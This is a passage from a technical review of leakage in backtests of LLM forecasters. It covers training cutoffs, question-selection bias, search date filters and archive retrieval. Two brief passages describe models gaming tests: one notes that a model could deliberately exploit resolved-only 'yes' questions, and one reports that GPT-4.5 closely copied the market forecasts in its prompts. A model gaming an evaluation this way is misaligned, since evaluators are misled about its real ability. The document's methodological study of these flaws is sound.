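The models' poor scores add to the uncertainty. Every model scored worse than 0.264 on the clean questions, so each would have done better by answering 50% every time. When all the forecasters do that badly, their ranking may depend mostly on how cautious their wrong answers were. This could explain how a small, old model reached sixth place.

The comparison between groups of models is stronger evidence. Douven averaged the forecasts of ten commercial models and, separately, those of five small models that run on a local computer. The small models' Brier score was 35.8% worse than the commercial models' on the full set, but only 8.9% worse on the clean set. The small models' score hardly changed, from 0.345 to 0.340, while the commercial models' score worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. The commercial models had mostly later cutoffs, so removing the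 questions from their training period worsened their score the most. On the 48 clean questions from the original set, the gap was 13.4%, so the 46 added questions do not explain why it narrowed.

### The newest models have the fewest usable questions

Douven's main set covers nearly two years, but the number of clean questions drops quickly as the cutoff moves later.

| Model's cutoff | Questions resolved after it, out of 208 |
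|---|---|
| September 2024 | 181 |
| November 2024 | 164 |
| January 2025 | 116 |
| July 2025 | 55 |
| August 2025 | 52 |

The set has no questions that resolved after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff of 30 April 2026, because the last one resolved in March. The shortage is worst just after a model's release, when few questions have had time to resolve and people most want to know how good the model is.

An evaluator who compares several models can use one common window for all of them, as Douven did, or filter the questions separately for each model. With a common window, every model answers the same questions, but only those that resolved after the latest cutoff can be used. Adding GPT-6 Astra to Douven's comparison would have left no questions. Separate filters, which LiveMedBench uses, keep more questions for the older models, but the models' scores then come from different questions and do not give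 a fair ranking. A compromise is to compare models in pairs, using all the questions that resolved after the later of the two cutoffs.

A common window also puts the models at different distances from the events. Douven's clean period began one month after Claude Opus 4.6's cutoff but two and a half years after Mistral 7B's, so the newer model had the advantage of more recent information. Models with different cutoffs can't answer the same questions and also forecast equally far ahead, so evaluators should report scores by distance from the cutoff as well as overall.

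The cutoff also limits how far ahead backtest questions can reach. Claude Fable 5.1 has a June cutoff, so on 5 December 2026 its longest possible backtest covers just over five months, and only a live evaluation can test it on events a year ahead. Questions about the near future resolve quickly, though, and give large samples.

The number of questions needed depends on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose the gap between two models' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. The 95% margin of error on the average gap is 1.96 × 0.2 ÷ √n. With 94 questions this is 0.04, and with 250, the middle of Douven's recommended range of 200 to 300, it is 0.025. Confirming a gap of 0.017, the size of the superforecasters' lead earlier in 2026, would take more than 500 questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent. An evaluator learns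 much less from twenty questions about the same election than from twenty about unrelated events.

### Why a recent date is no guarantee

New documents often contain old information. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled about 500 texts from new Wikipedia pages and BBC news articles for *Is Your LLM Outdated?* and had GPT-4o sort them by content. Almost 98% of the Wikipedia texts were about historical matters, while about 92% of the BBC texts covered recent events. One Wikipedia article from January 2017 was a history of India. A question written from such a page would have a recent date, but a model could have learned the answer years before.

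News articles also repeat old facts. In OKBench, Li and colleagues found questions about facts such as the boxer George Foreman's birth date, which their program had taken from an article published that day. Reviewers judged 92% of 200 sampled questions to be clear, and several of the rest relied on past information. Other questions are about stories that have run for months, so a model can make a good guess from what it already knows. Gemma 3 27B answered 54% correctly without seeing the articles, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Wu and colleagues add that exam questions and coding problems can reappear under a new date, so they require the fact itself to have changed.

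### What a drop after the cutoff can mean

A drop in scores after the cutoff is also hard to interpret because the newer questions may be harder. Yan and colleagues tested 38 models on LiveMedBench, and 32 scored lower on cases published after their own cutoff than on the full set. The largest drop was about four percentage points. Because the full set includes the newer cases, this comparison understates the difference between old and new cases. The 32 results are also not independent, because the models answered many of the same cases. If the recent cases happened to be harder, most scores would fall together.

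Wu and colleagues also found that most models did worse after the cutoff, even though the prompt included an article with the answer. Mistral-Nemo-12B chose the correct option 91.0% of the time in the earliest period and 85.5% in the last, while its choice of the outdated option rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. The model probably relied on its older knowledge instead of the article. Some models started to decline before their cutoff, which Wu and colleagues attribute to thin coverage of the latest events in the training data. Missing background can therefore lower a model's score even when it has seen none of the answers.

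Yan and colleagues tried to measure the effect of missing knowledge by testing six models on cases from January 2026, first without help and then with medical texts from a search system. Qwen3-14B scored 15.45% on the full set, 8.68% on the January cases without the texts, and 15.47% on them with the texts. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.23% to 36.84% and recovered only to 37.17%. The texts could not restore a memory of the original discussions, so Qwen's full recovery suggests that it lacked background knowledge. However, the texts might have helped just as much on the older cases, so an evaluator would have to test those with the texts too.

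Scores can also stay level after the cutoff for reasons that have little to do with leakage. Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj (2026), in *ORQA*, wrote 480 questions from official sources for 116 occupations, such as workplace safety rules for veterinarians. Of the 15 models they tested, 14 did at least as well on questions whose sources appeared after their cutoff as on earlier ones. Krishnan and colleagues take this as evidence against memorisation, but the sample is small. They could date only 219 questions, and 133 of those dates came from a general estimate for the website. For GPT-5.4, only three questions came after the cutoff, so its 77.8% score on them is seven correct answers in nine attempts.

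Cutoff dates are uncertain. Krishnan and colleagues use January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and June 2025 for GPT-5.4, while Douven uses August 2025 and September 2024, respectively. If Douven's date for Claude is right, some questions that were supposedly clean for Claude had sources from within its training period. A safety agency may also publish a new page that restates an old rule, and a model could then answer correctly from earlier documents.

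Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues (2026), in *HouseholdBench*, likewise report that models predict answers to US household surveys as well after their cutoffs as before. They use one dividing date, 16 February 2026, for all 13 models, and acknowledge that it is later than most of the cutoffs but not all. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have later cutoffs, so their training text could already include survey data released in the weeks after the dividing date. For these two models, similar scores before and after that date do not rule out leakage.

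## Choosing past questions that do not give away their answers

Logical leakage can affect even questions that resolve after a model's cutoff. Evaluators build a backtest after the outcomes are known, and those outcomes can influence which questions they keep and how they word them.

### Questions that can have only one answer

The time traveller's question about alien life could only have the answer "yes", because its deadline had not passed. A question about whether something will last can only have the answer "no" before its deadline. Paleka and colleagues use a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She died in 2022, so a backtest in 2025 could include the question. But she would not have turned 100 until April 2026, so a forecaster who knew that the test took place in 2025 could rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. The question has been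 safe since April 2026, because by then an evaluator could have recorded either answer.

Keeping only questions that have already resolved can have a large effect on scores. Suppose that in January 2024 a forecasting site lists 1,000 questions of the form "Will X happen before 2036?". Each event has a 30% chance of happening by the deadline and a 10% chance of happening by December 2026. In December 2026, about 100 of the events have happened and the rest of the questions are still open. An evaluator who keeps only resolved questions gets a test set in which every answer is "yes".

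A forecaster who gives the correct probability of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on these questions, about twice as bad as answering 50% every time. A forecaster who always answers 100% gets a perfect score of zero. If the evaluator waited until 2036 and used all 1,000 questions, the forecaster who answers 30% would score 0.21 and the one who answers 100% would score 0.70. A model can only exploit the pattern deliberately if it knows roughly when the test takes place, but any model that tends to say "yes" benefits from the selection.

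Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a perfect forecaster who knew the exact probability of each. As long as some deadlines had not yet passed, the resolved events had happened more often than forecast, so the perfect forecaster looked too cautious. The forecasts matched the outcomes only once every deadline had passed.

Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions collected in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines after that date, but including them raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes for the same forecasts by 1.47 percentage points.

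To prevent this, Paleka and colleagues propose including a question in a backtest only if the evaluator could have verified every possible answer by the evaluation date. For most questions, this means that the deadline has passed. The rule removes all 1,000 questions in the example above. In Lehmann's data it removes the 35, including one on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026 and one on whether the United States would relist the gray wolf as threatened or endangered before 2030. An evaluator in December 2026 can use the Taliban question but not the wolf question.

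The relevant date is the question's deadline, not the day it closed. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses only Polymarket events that start and close within a set period. A market may close early because the event has happened, so a filter like this prevents the bias only if it uses the scheduled closing date.

Paleka and colleagues found questions that break the rule in published tests. Halawi and colleagues had collected questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?". At least 3.8% of that set had resolved early, so answering them took no forecasting. In a set by Tao and colleagues, the share was at least 10%. If a model answers the early-resolved questions perfectly and scores 0.20 on the rest, its average falls to 0.192 on the first set and 0.18 on the second. The 0.02 drop on the second set is larger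 than the lead that superforecasters held over the best models on ForecastBench earlier in 2026.

### Questions written afterwards from the news

People who write questions before an event don't know the answers, but many of their questions are unusable. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, checked 50 raw questions from forecasting sites and found only 28% well defined. Some concerned the writer's own chess rating, and others gave no date. Dai and colleagues therefore built Daily Oracle, which generates questions from news articles after the event.

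For each day, their program selects six articles from five American outlets, three at random and three from that day's biggest stories. One language model summarises what is new in each article, and another writes two true/false questions and two multiple-choice questions with their answers. The answer to the first true/false question is meant to be "yes" and the answer to the second "no". The model then invents three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. Finally, a model gives each question 0, 1 or 2 points on each of seven criteria, such as whether anyone could have answered it before the article appeared. The program keeps questions that score at least 13 of the 14 points. The set has 31,510 questions about events from 2020 to 2024.

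This method favours events that happened. Paleka and colleagues point out that newspapers report that schools in Nevada are closing but seldom report that schools elsewhere are staying open. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the same bias.

The questions can also be too specific. One question is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would put the chance close to zero, but the answer is "yes". Nobody would have thought of the question before the body turned up, so the question's existence is strong evidence that the answer is "yes".

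Asking for one "yes" and one "no" question per article balances the answers, but the wording can still reveal them. One of the "no" questions is whether the prosecution's key witness in the New York hush money trial will be someone other than Michael Cohen. The odd phrasing suggests that the model started from the fact that Cohen was the witness and negated it. Paleka and colleagues call this balancing a partial fix, because the questions remain too specific.

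Other questions never get written. If a company shuts down in early 2025, reporters soon stop writing about it. In 2024 a forecaster could reasonably have been asked about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. A program that writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to produce that one. The same probably happens with questions about people who leave public life. This is a form of survivorship bias, and it makes a forecaster who never expects a company to fail or a politician to retire look better on such a test than in practice.

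Open-ended questions can also give away their answers. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated one about who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which implies that parliament will confirm someone by that date. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), a similarly built test, DeepSeek V4 Pro often predicted outcomes such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. These predictions may have been reasonable, but questions written from news reports will rarely have such answers.

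### What the audit of Daily Oracle measured

Paleka and colleagues tested how much of Daily Oracle a model could answer from the questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the set's earlier questions and tested it on later ones. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. They report that DeBERTa got over 80% of these questions right, and up to 80% of the four-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%. When they rebuilt the pipeline with a newer model and better prompts, DeBERTa still got 55% of the four-choice questions right. It got 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from Manifold.

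DeBERTa had no knowledge of the events, so it must have learned patterns in how the program writes true and false answers. Large language models seem to have used these patterns much less. The eight that Dai and colleagues tested had not trained on Daily Oracle's questions, and the best averaged 64% on true/false questions from 2024, well below DeBERTa's figure. The audit therefore shows which patterns a forecaster could exploit, but not how much they raised the published scores. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that these faults inflated any published result.

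They also estimate that over 90% of the questions in Daily Oracle are ones nobody would have asked in advance. They describe this figure as subjective, and it is much weaker evidence than the classifier's accuracy. The figures for the other two sets, 3.8% and 10%, are minimums based on counts of questions that had resolved early, which other researchers can check.

### Cleaning questions, or writing them without the outcome

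Later projects have tried to remove leaks from news-based questions. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 questions from 248,000 articles and kept 7% of the questions. Although they had instructed the model not to reveal the answers, over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer word for word. A second model rewrote or rejected about 90% of these, and a search for the exact answer text found the rest. This search cannot detect questions that give away the answer in other words.

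They also found that a model trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Training on the same number of questions without leaks improved its forecasting.

News reports can also appear long after the answer is clear. One question that Goel and colleagues discarded from FutureSim asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over its measles status. The organisation named Mexico in January. But Canada had lost its status the previous November, and only the United States and Mexico were still approaching the limit for losing theirs, so a model with web search judged that the answer was already clear in November. Goel and colleagues had models look for the earliest date when the answer to each question was clear. They also removed questions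 that models could answer confidently from search results up to June 2025, and ended up with 330 questions from more than 10,000 articles.

Writing questions without using the outcome is safer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, set an as-of date of 1 July 2026 and looked for scheduled events in calendars published before that date. A template turns each event into a question, and a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier figures. For example, one question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. Writing it requires no knowledge of the result, which came out on 13 August. For one-off events such as elections, they used older news and questions that were open on Polymarket on 1 July. However, they admit that some questions in the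 first release were written with the outcomes visible.

Another approach is to include every case of a defined type. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026) collected 1,648 company takeovers from 2022 to 2025 for *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* and asked whether each deal would close. The takeovers had to meet fixed criteria, such as a minimum value of about $1 billion. Failed deals qualify on the same terms as successful ones, so the set does not depend on which deals made the news. The rule on deadlines still applies because American takeovers typically take about six months to close, so very recent deals with known outcomes will be those that closed or collapsed unusually quickly.

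### Checks to run before the test

An evaluator can repeat the DeBERTa test on any question set large enough to train on. The classifier should see only the question text, and the test questions should be later than the training questions. A high score is a warning that the questions may give away their answers, but a score slightly above chance may be harmless, because a classifier could learn legitimate patterns from the text, such as that most bills do not pass.

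Counting the "yes" and "no" answers also helps, because a constant guess looks skilful on an unbalanced set. Dai and colleagues found that 64% of the filtered questions from forecasting sites resolved "no". In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), a study of how news affects forecasts, only 15% of the news-related ForecastBench questions resolved "yes". In Jajal and colleagues' set, 84% of the deals closed. The table compares two constant guesses on these sets and on the 100 questions from the example above. The last column uses the formula b(1 − b), where b is the share of "yes" answers.

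| Question set | Share of "yes" | Score for always answering 50% | Score for always answering the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered questions from forecasting sites | 36% | 0.25 | 0.230 |
| News-related ForecastBench questions | 15% | 0.25 | 0.128 |
| Takeovers that closed | 84% | 0.25 | 0.134 |
| "Before 2036" questions resolved early | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

A model with a Brier score of 0.13 on the ForecastBench questions beats the 0.25 from always answering 50%, but does no better than always answering 15%. The constant answer should be the share of earlier questions of the same kind that resolved yes, since the share in the test itself is not known until the outcomes are. Jajal and colleagues also report a Brier score that gives failed and completed deals equal total weight. On that score, always answering 84% gets about 0.37, which is worse than always answering 50%.

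A balanced set can still fail the classifier test, as Daily Oracle did, so evaluators should run both checks.

Finally, someone should review a sample of the questions and judge whether a person could and would have asked them on the as-of date. Daily Oracle includes a question about how many American states the total solar eclipse of April 2024 will cross, "as reported by February 2024". Astronomers had calculated the path years earlier, so a reviewer would reject it as a forecasting question.

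Readers may disagree about less obvious cases. Dai and colleagues had four people rate 60 questions on their seven criteria. The raters' agreement beyond chance on whether anyone could have answered a question before publication was only 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That measure can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all the ratings are the same. The result therefore does not prove that the judgement is impossible, but it does mean that one reader's opinion is not enough. Evaluators could hide the answers and mix the generated questions with ones that people really asked in advance. If readers can easily pick out the generated ones, the set does not resemble real forecasting.

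### When the model has seen the crowd's forecast

Even a well-chosen question causes a problem if the evaluator compares the model with human forecasters whose forecasts were in its training data. Paleka and colleagues cite a Manifold question on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasoning since May 2023, so later models may have trained on both the probabilities and the arguments. A model that repeats them will match the crowd without any forecasting skill. This is not hindsight leakage if the forecasts predate the as-of date, but it undermines any claim that the model forecasts as well as people.

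The Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's answers to ForecastBench's market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts. The model gave exactly the market forecast on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its answers were within 0.5 percentage points of the market forecast. The institute keeps a separate ranking of models that do not receive market forecasts. Good Judgment objects that the institute, in its claim of parity from July 2026, did not examine whether the leading systems still copy market forecasts.

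One remedy is to withhold the crowd's forecast from the model. Ye and colleagues keep market probabilities out of the prompt and use them only for comparison, while Wang and colleagues block pages from known prediction markets. This works for supplied documents but cannot remove forecasts the model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues instead suggest giving every model the market's forecast and scoring how much the model improves on it.

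*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, measures this by combining the two forecasts:

combined forecast = w × model + (1 − w) × market.

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the value that best fits the outcomes. If the system only copies the market, the combination cannot beat the market alone. On a set of heavily traded questions, the market was more accurate than the system, but the best combination gave the system about a third of the weight and beat both. The system must therefore have added something that the market price lacked.

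A simpler check is to measure the correlation between a model's forecasts and the market's. Jajal and colleagues' takeover model could see documents that mentioned share prices, which reflect what investors expect. Its forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities implied by those prices and had a correlation of only 0.36 with them, so copying the market cannot explain its result.

The crowd's forecast also has to date from the same time as the model's information. Douven compares each model with the market price at that model's cutoff, because the closing price reflects news the model could not have known. A crowd forecast that is too old gives the model an unfair advantage. ForecastBench's market forecasts are typically ten days old when models submit their answers, so a model with web search can beat them just by finding newer information.

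The choice of questions can also put the crowd at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues remove events where the market had already given the actual outcome a probability near 100%. Suppose a market gives 95% to each of 100 events, and 95 of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.0475. If the evaluator drops the 95 that happened, the market's score on the remaining five is 0.90. A fair filter would drop all 100 regardless of outcome. The market still beat all 12 models in Ye and colleagues' test, so the filter does not explain the market's lead and may have made it look smaller.

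## Keeping later documents out of the search results

Most backtests let the model search for background, as a human forecaster would. The evaluator then has to ensure that a search returns only what it would have returned on the as-of date. Evaluators usually rely on a search engine's date filter. Google, for example, accepts "before:2021-11-11" in a query, and DuckDuckGo lets users set a date range. Other evaluators filter by the publication date displayed on each page.

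Both methods check a page's date but return its current version. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) gives the example of a game preview that its publisher later rewrites as a report with the final score. The page keeps its early date, so it passes a filter with a cutoff before the game. The filter also removes legitimate material, because it drops pages with no date.

### How often date filters fail

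El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured leakage on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries for each question. The researchers ran the queries on Google and DuckDuckGo with the as-of date set to the day the question opened, and downloaded about 100 pages per question from each engine. DuckDuckGo gave usable results for 389 questions. About a third of the pages from each engine contained information from after the as-of date.

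Not all of that information helps a forecaster, so the researchers had the open model GPT-OSS-120B score each page from 0 to 4. A 0 means the page has no later information or only irrelevant details, such as a 2024 copyright notice. The examples in the table refer to a made-up question about whether countries X and Y will ratify a treaty by 2024. The last two columns give the share of questions with at least one page at that score or higher.

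| Score | Meaning | Example | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | The treaty's secretariat renames a working group | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | Weak hint | X joins a related initiative | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Major leak | X's parliament introduces a ratification bill | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | Direct answer | The official registry lists Y as ineligible to ratify | 41.0% | 54.8% |

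To check the grading model, two people scored 134 pages on the same scale. If 0 and 1 count as the same score, since neither helps a forecaster, the model agreed with them on 76.1% of the pages. Its weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.85. It gave a 4 to 18 of the 21 pages that people had scored 4, and to five pages that they had scored 3.

The shares in the table may be somewhat too high. One page is enough to count a question as leaking, so with about 100 pages per question, even rare false alarms add up. The researchers also refined the grader's instructions using the same 134 pages, which may make the agreement look higher than it is. They gave the grader the correct answer too, so it could mistake a good early prediction for a leak. But even if half of the direct answers on Google were false alarms, about one question in five would still have its answer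 in the search results.

Older as-of dates leave more time for pages to change. On Google, 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. But a recent as-of date does not prevent leakage. Tao and colleagues saved the results of four commercial search services while 150 prediction-market questions were open in September 2026. When they ran the same queries again with date filters on after the markets had settled, the results made the outcome almost explicit for up to 92% of the questions.

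### Four ways for later information to get in

El Lahib and colleagues traced the leaks to four causes. The simplest is that people update pages after publishing them. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a missile-launch database first published in 2017, but its maintainers had kept adding launches through 2023.

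Boxes of related articles can leak later information even if nobody edits the main text. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose body contained no later information, but a snippet beside it was about a missile launch in December 2023.

Some timestamps are wrong. Another question from November 2021 asked whether any state would join NATO before 2024. The search returned a page marked as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. An evaluator who checked only that date would have let the page through.

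Finally, a page can reveal the answer by leaving something out. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024. The search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025 that did not mention a war, so a model could infer that the answer was "no". El Lahib and colleagues never scored such omissions above 3, because they are not proof. Such omissions are hard to screen out, since a program that searches the text for the outcome will find nothing.

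### What the leaked pages do to forecasts

El Lahib and colleagues then gave GPT-OSS-120B different sets of the pages from Google and compared its Brier scores on 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's cutoff.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
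| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages, the model did about as well as someone who always answers 50%, and the worst leaks cut its error score by more than half. The model did slightly worse with only the pages that directly revealed the answer than when it also had pages scored 3 for leakage. El Lahib and colleagues suggest that the extra pages helped the model avoid relying on a single misread passage.

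The drop from 0.242 to 0.108 is larger than leakage would cause in an ordinary backtest. The researchers chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page with the direct answer, and they gave the model only the leaking pages. In a real search, the model would have to find those five or so pages among more than 70 clean ones. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so if it misread a page when grading, it would tend to misread it the same way when forecasting.

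If only the 41% of questions with a direct answer on Google improved by 0.134, the average over all questions would improve by about 0.055. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, reports a test closer to normal use, in which a model forecast 150 resolved Polymarket questions from search results. When the model searched stored snapshots of the web, it scored level with the market price. When the search had only a publication-date filter, leakage let it beat the market by 0.052.

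### Old pages chosen with later knowledge

Search results can leak later information even if every page is unchanged, because a modern search engine chooses and orders old pages in a way that reflects what has become important since. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, although the date had no strong link to American politics until the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Results for "wuhan" from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

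Other searches gave similar results. When a search for "Yamal" was limited to the first half of 2022, one of the top five results was a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then a 14-year-old footballer. Yamal is also a gas-producing region of Russia, and one would expect pages about the region to dominate the results for that period. A search for "October 7" limited to dates before 2022 prominently returned pages about conflict in the Middle East. A search for "June 18" mostly returned neutral pages about the date, and none mentioned the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that day in 1815.

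Paleka and colleagues present these cases as likely but unproven. Some of the pages might have ranked highly anyway, and proving otherwise would require a record of Google's rankings at the time. *OWE-Bench* tests this more systematically with matched pairs of research papers and software packages. Its snapshot search slightly favoured items that became prominent after the as-of date, about as much as a live search did. Even a small bias could matter for a question such as which of several new products will succeed, because the ranking is a clue to the answer.

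Figures can also change after publication. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original numbers. In a backtest set in early 2001, the revised earnings would show the model a company in trouble, while investors at the time saw a successful one. Evaluators need the figures as first published, which Wang and colleagues used for the thresholds in their questions.

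### Why discarding the leaking pages is not enough

An evaluator can use a language model to remove search results that contain information from after the forecast date. This filter misses some leaks and can also bias the test. Suppose a news page reports in June that a merger will probably fail, and the publisher updates the page in October when the merger goes through. The filter removes the updated page, which also removes the June report. That report might have misled a forecaster in June, but the model being tested never sees it. Paleka and colleagues warn that this overestimates the model's ability.

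Removing updated pages can also bias results the other way, because their earlier versions may have contained good evidence. People tend to update the pages that matter most to a question, so removing every updated page may leave mostly background material. This may help explain why El Lahib and colleagues' model did no better with 73 clean pages than with none.

A filter that has access to the answer can also remove documents that were available before the outcome was known. Wang and colleagues criticise another system, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter receives both the question and the known outcome. The filter withheld a forecast of award nominations because it matched the result, although the forecast was published two days before the announcement and a person could have read it then.

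Wang and colleagues use a language model to review each page without showing it the question or the answer. The reviewer removes leftover blocks, such as lists of recommended articles, and then judges only whether the remaining text was public before the as-of date. If any of that text is later or its timing is unclear, the system withholds the whole page, which also excludes some legitimate pages. The system replaces Wikipedia articles with their last version before the as-of date. It never passes on the search engine's titles and snippets, because these are written today.

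The reviewer withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. The researchers checked its decisions by having it review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning effort. It reached the same decision on 95.7%, but found later information in 14 pages, or 0.5%, that it had passed the first time. If such pages are spread evenly, a model shown 100 pages for a question has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one, though few of them would reveal the answer.

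### Storing the pages in advance

The safest way to know which pages were online on a given day is to save them that day. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) gives each question its own offline collection of tens of thousands of pages. The paper reports that, on questions that were still open, forecasts made from these collections were comparable to those made with the live internet.

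Saving pages in advance takes a lot of work before anyone knows which ones will matter. According to *Backtesting with LLMs*, FutureSearch builds its benchmark by having agents research each question while it is still open, and they typically save 10,000 to 20,000 pages. The second edition has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 pages for each (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*). An evaluator cannot go back and build such a collection for a date that has passed.

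The collections also become outdated as new models come out. Claude Opus 4.7, with a cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after October 2025, so the second edition cannot fairly test it. A third edition has 2,386 questions, with as-of dates in late April and May 2026.

When an agent forecasts badly, it can be hard to tell whether its document collection has gaps or the agent lacks skill. Liptay and colleagues ran the same agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The researchers could not tell whether the necessary page was missing, the question was too hard for the agent, or the outcome was unlikely.

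Storing the pages does not fully solve the ranking problem either. FutureSearch says its search tool, RetroSearch, first sends the query to a live Google search. It then removes every result that is not in its database or other archives, writes new snippets from the stored text and returns what remains. Today's Google search therefore still determines which old pages appear and in what order. Wang and colleagues point out that the same query can also return different results on different days.

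Tao and colleagues avoid this with a program that sends queries about open questions to four search services every two days and saves the results, so the ranking dates from the same day as the pages. A model can later read these records in order, as if the events had not yet happened. Every model tested on them did worse than the market.

However, the recorded results depend on the search service. Different services returned largely different pages for the same queries, and switching between them changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the spread between models. A score based on one service's records may therefore not hold for a model that uses another.

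### Searching with older or simpler tools

Evaluators who have a collection of old pages can avoid ranking by later knowledge if they choose the search method carefully. Paleka and colleagues suggest two options. One is an embedding model, a program that turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together, trained before the as-of date. The other is a search that only matches words, such as TF-IDF. In its basic form, TF-IDF gives each word of the query a weight in each document:

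weight = number of times the word appears in the document × ln(N ÷ n),

where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Rare words therefore count for more. The method knows nothing about the world, but its counts can still leak. Suppose that 100 of a million documents contained the word "omicron" before a virus variant received that name, so that ln(N ÷ n) was 9.2. If the collection later grew to two million documents and 200,000 contained the word, the value would fall to 2.3, and the ranking of the old documents would change.

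Wang and colleagues use a similar method called BM25 and compute its counts only from documents that predate the as-of date. Their archive has about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026 and 684 Wikipedia articles, each in its last version before that date. Because every page was saved before the as-of date, no reviewer has to check it for later information.

Paleka and colleagues warn that simpler search may find much worse results. In Wang and colleagues' test, the loss in accuracy was modest. Converted from their scale to Brier scores, where lower is better, GPT-6 Astra's results were 0.209 without search, 0.180 with the archive alone, 0.174 with the reviewed web search alone and 0.173 with both. The live web helped most on technology, health and culture, probably because a news archive lacks many company and regulator pages.

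The small difference between the archive and the web search is also some evidence that leakage was limited. If the reviewer had missed many later pages, the web search should have had a much larger advantage.

### HINDCAST: a strict date rule on every record

Unlike news pages, which change, an archive of dated posts can stay fixed. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of public Reddit posts and comments from between January 2024 and January 2026. After deleted, very short and little-read items were removed, it held about 221,000 posts and 18 million comments from 20 forums. Each record has an exact creation time, and the database returns it only if that time is earlier than the as-of date. The database applies this rule to every search and every direct request for a post, a comment thread or an author's history, so the rule does not depend on the model following instructions.

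The questions come from Polymarket. The as-of date is the day before a market closes, or 31 January 2026 if the market closes after the archive ends. Most do, and half of them close at least 23 days after their as-of date. Ye and colleagues tested nine open models on 216 markets, five times each, with and without access to the archive.

The archive improved the Brier score of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179, and its accuracy rose from 64.6% to 72.8%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 worsened from 0.256 to 0.318, which Ye and colleagues attribute to long chains of reasoning that crowded out the evidence.

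Search helped most on sports, awards and trading, where people discuss checkable facts before the event. It did the most harm on entertainment, where many questions were about whether a certain song would top the Billboard chart that week. The answer was nearly always "no". The models usually predicted this without the archive, but when they searched it, fans' excitement about new releases pushed their predictions toward "yes".

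The selection of the markets weakens these results. Ye and colleagues wanted only questions that Reddit had discussed, so they ran an automatic probe on 3,427 resolved markets. For each possible outcome, a language model wrote five queries, graded the posts it found and computed

score = 2 × strong support + weak support − contrary evidence.

It then rated how strongly the posts supported the side that had won, and Ye and colleagues kept only markets rated "strong". Wang and colleagues object that this favours questions whose answers are already in the archive.

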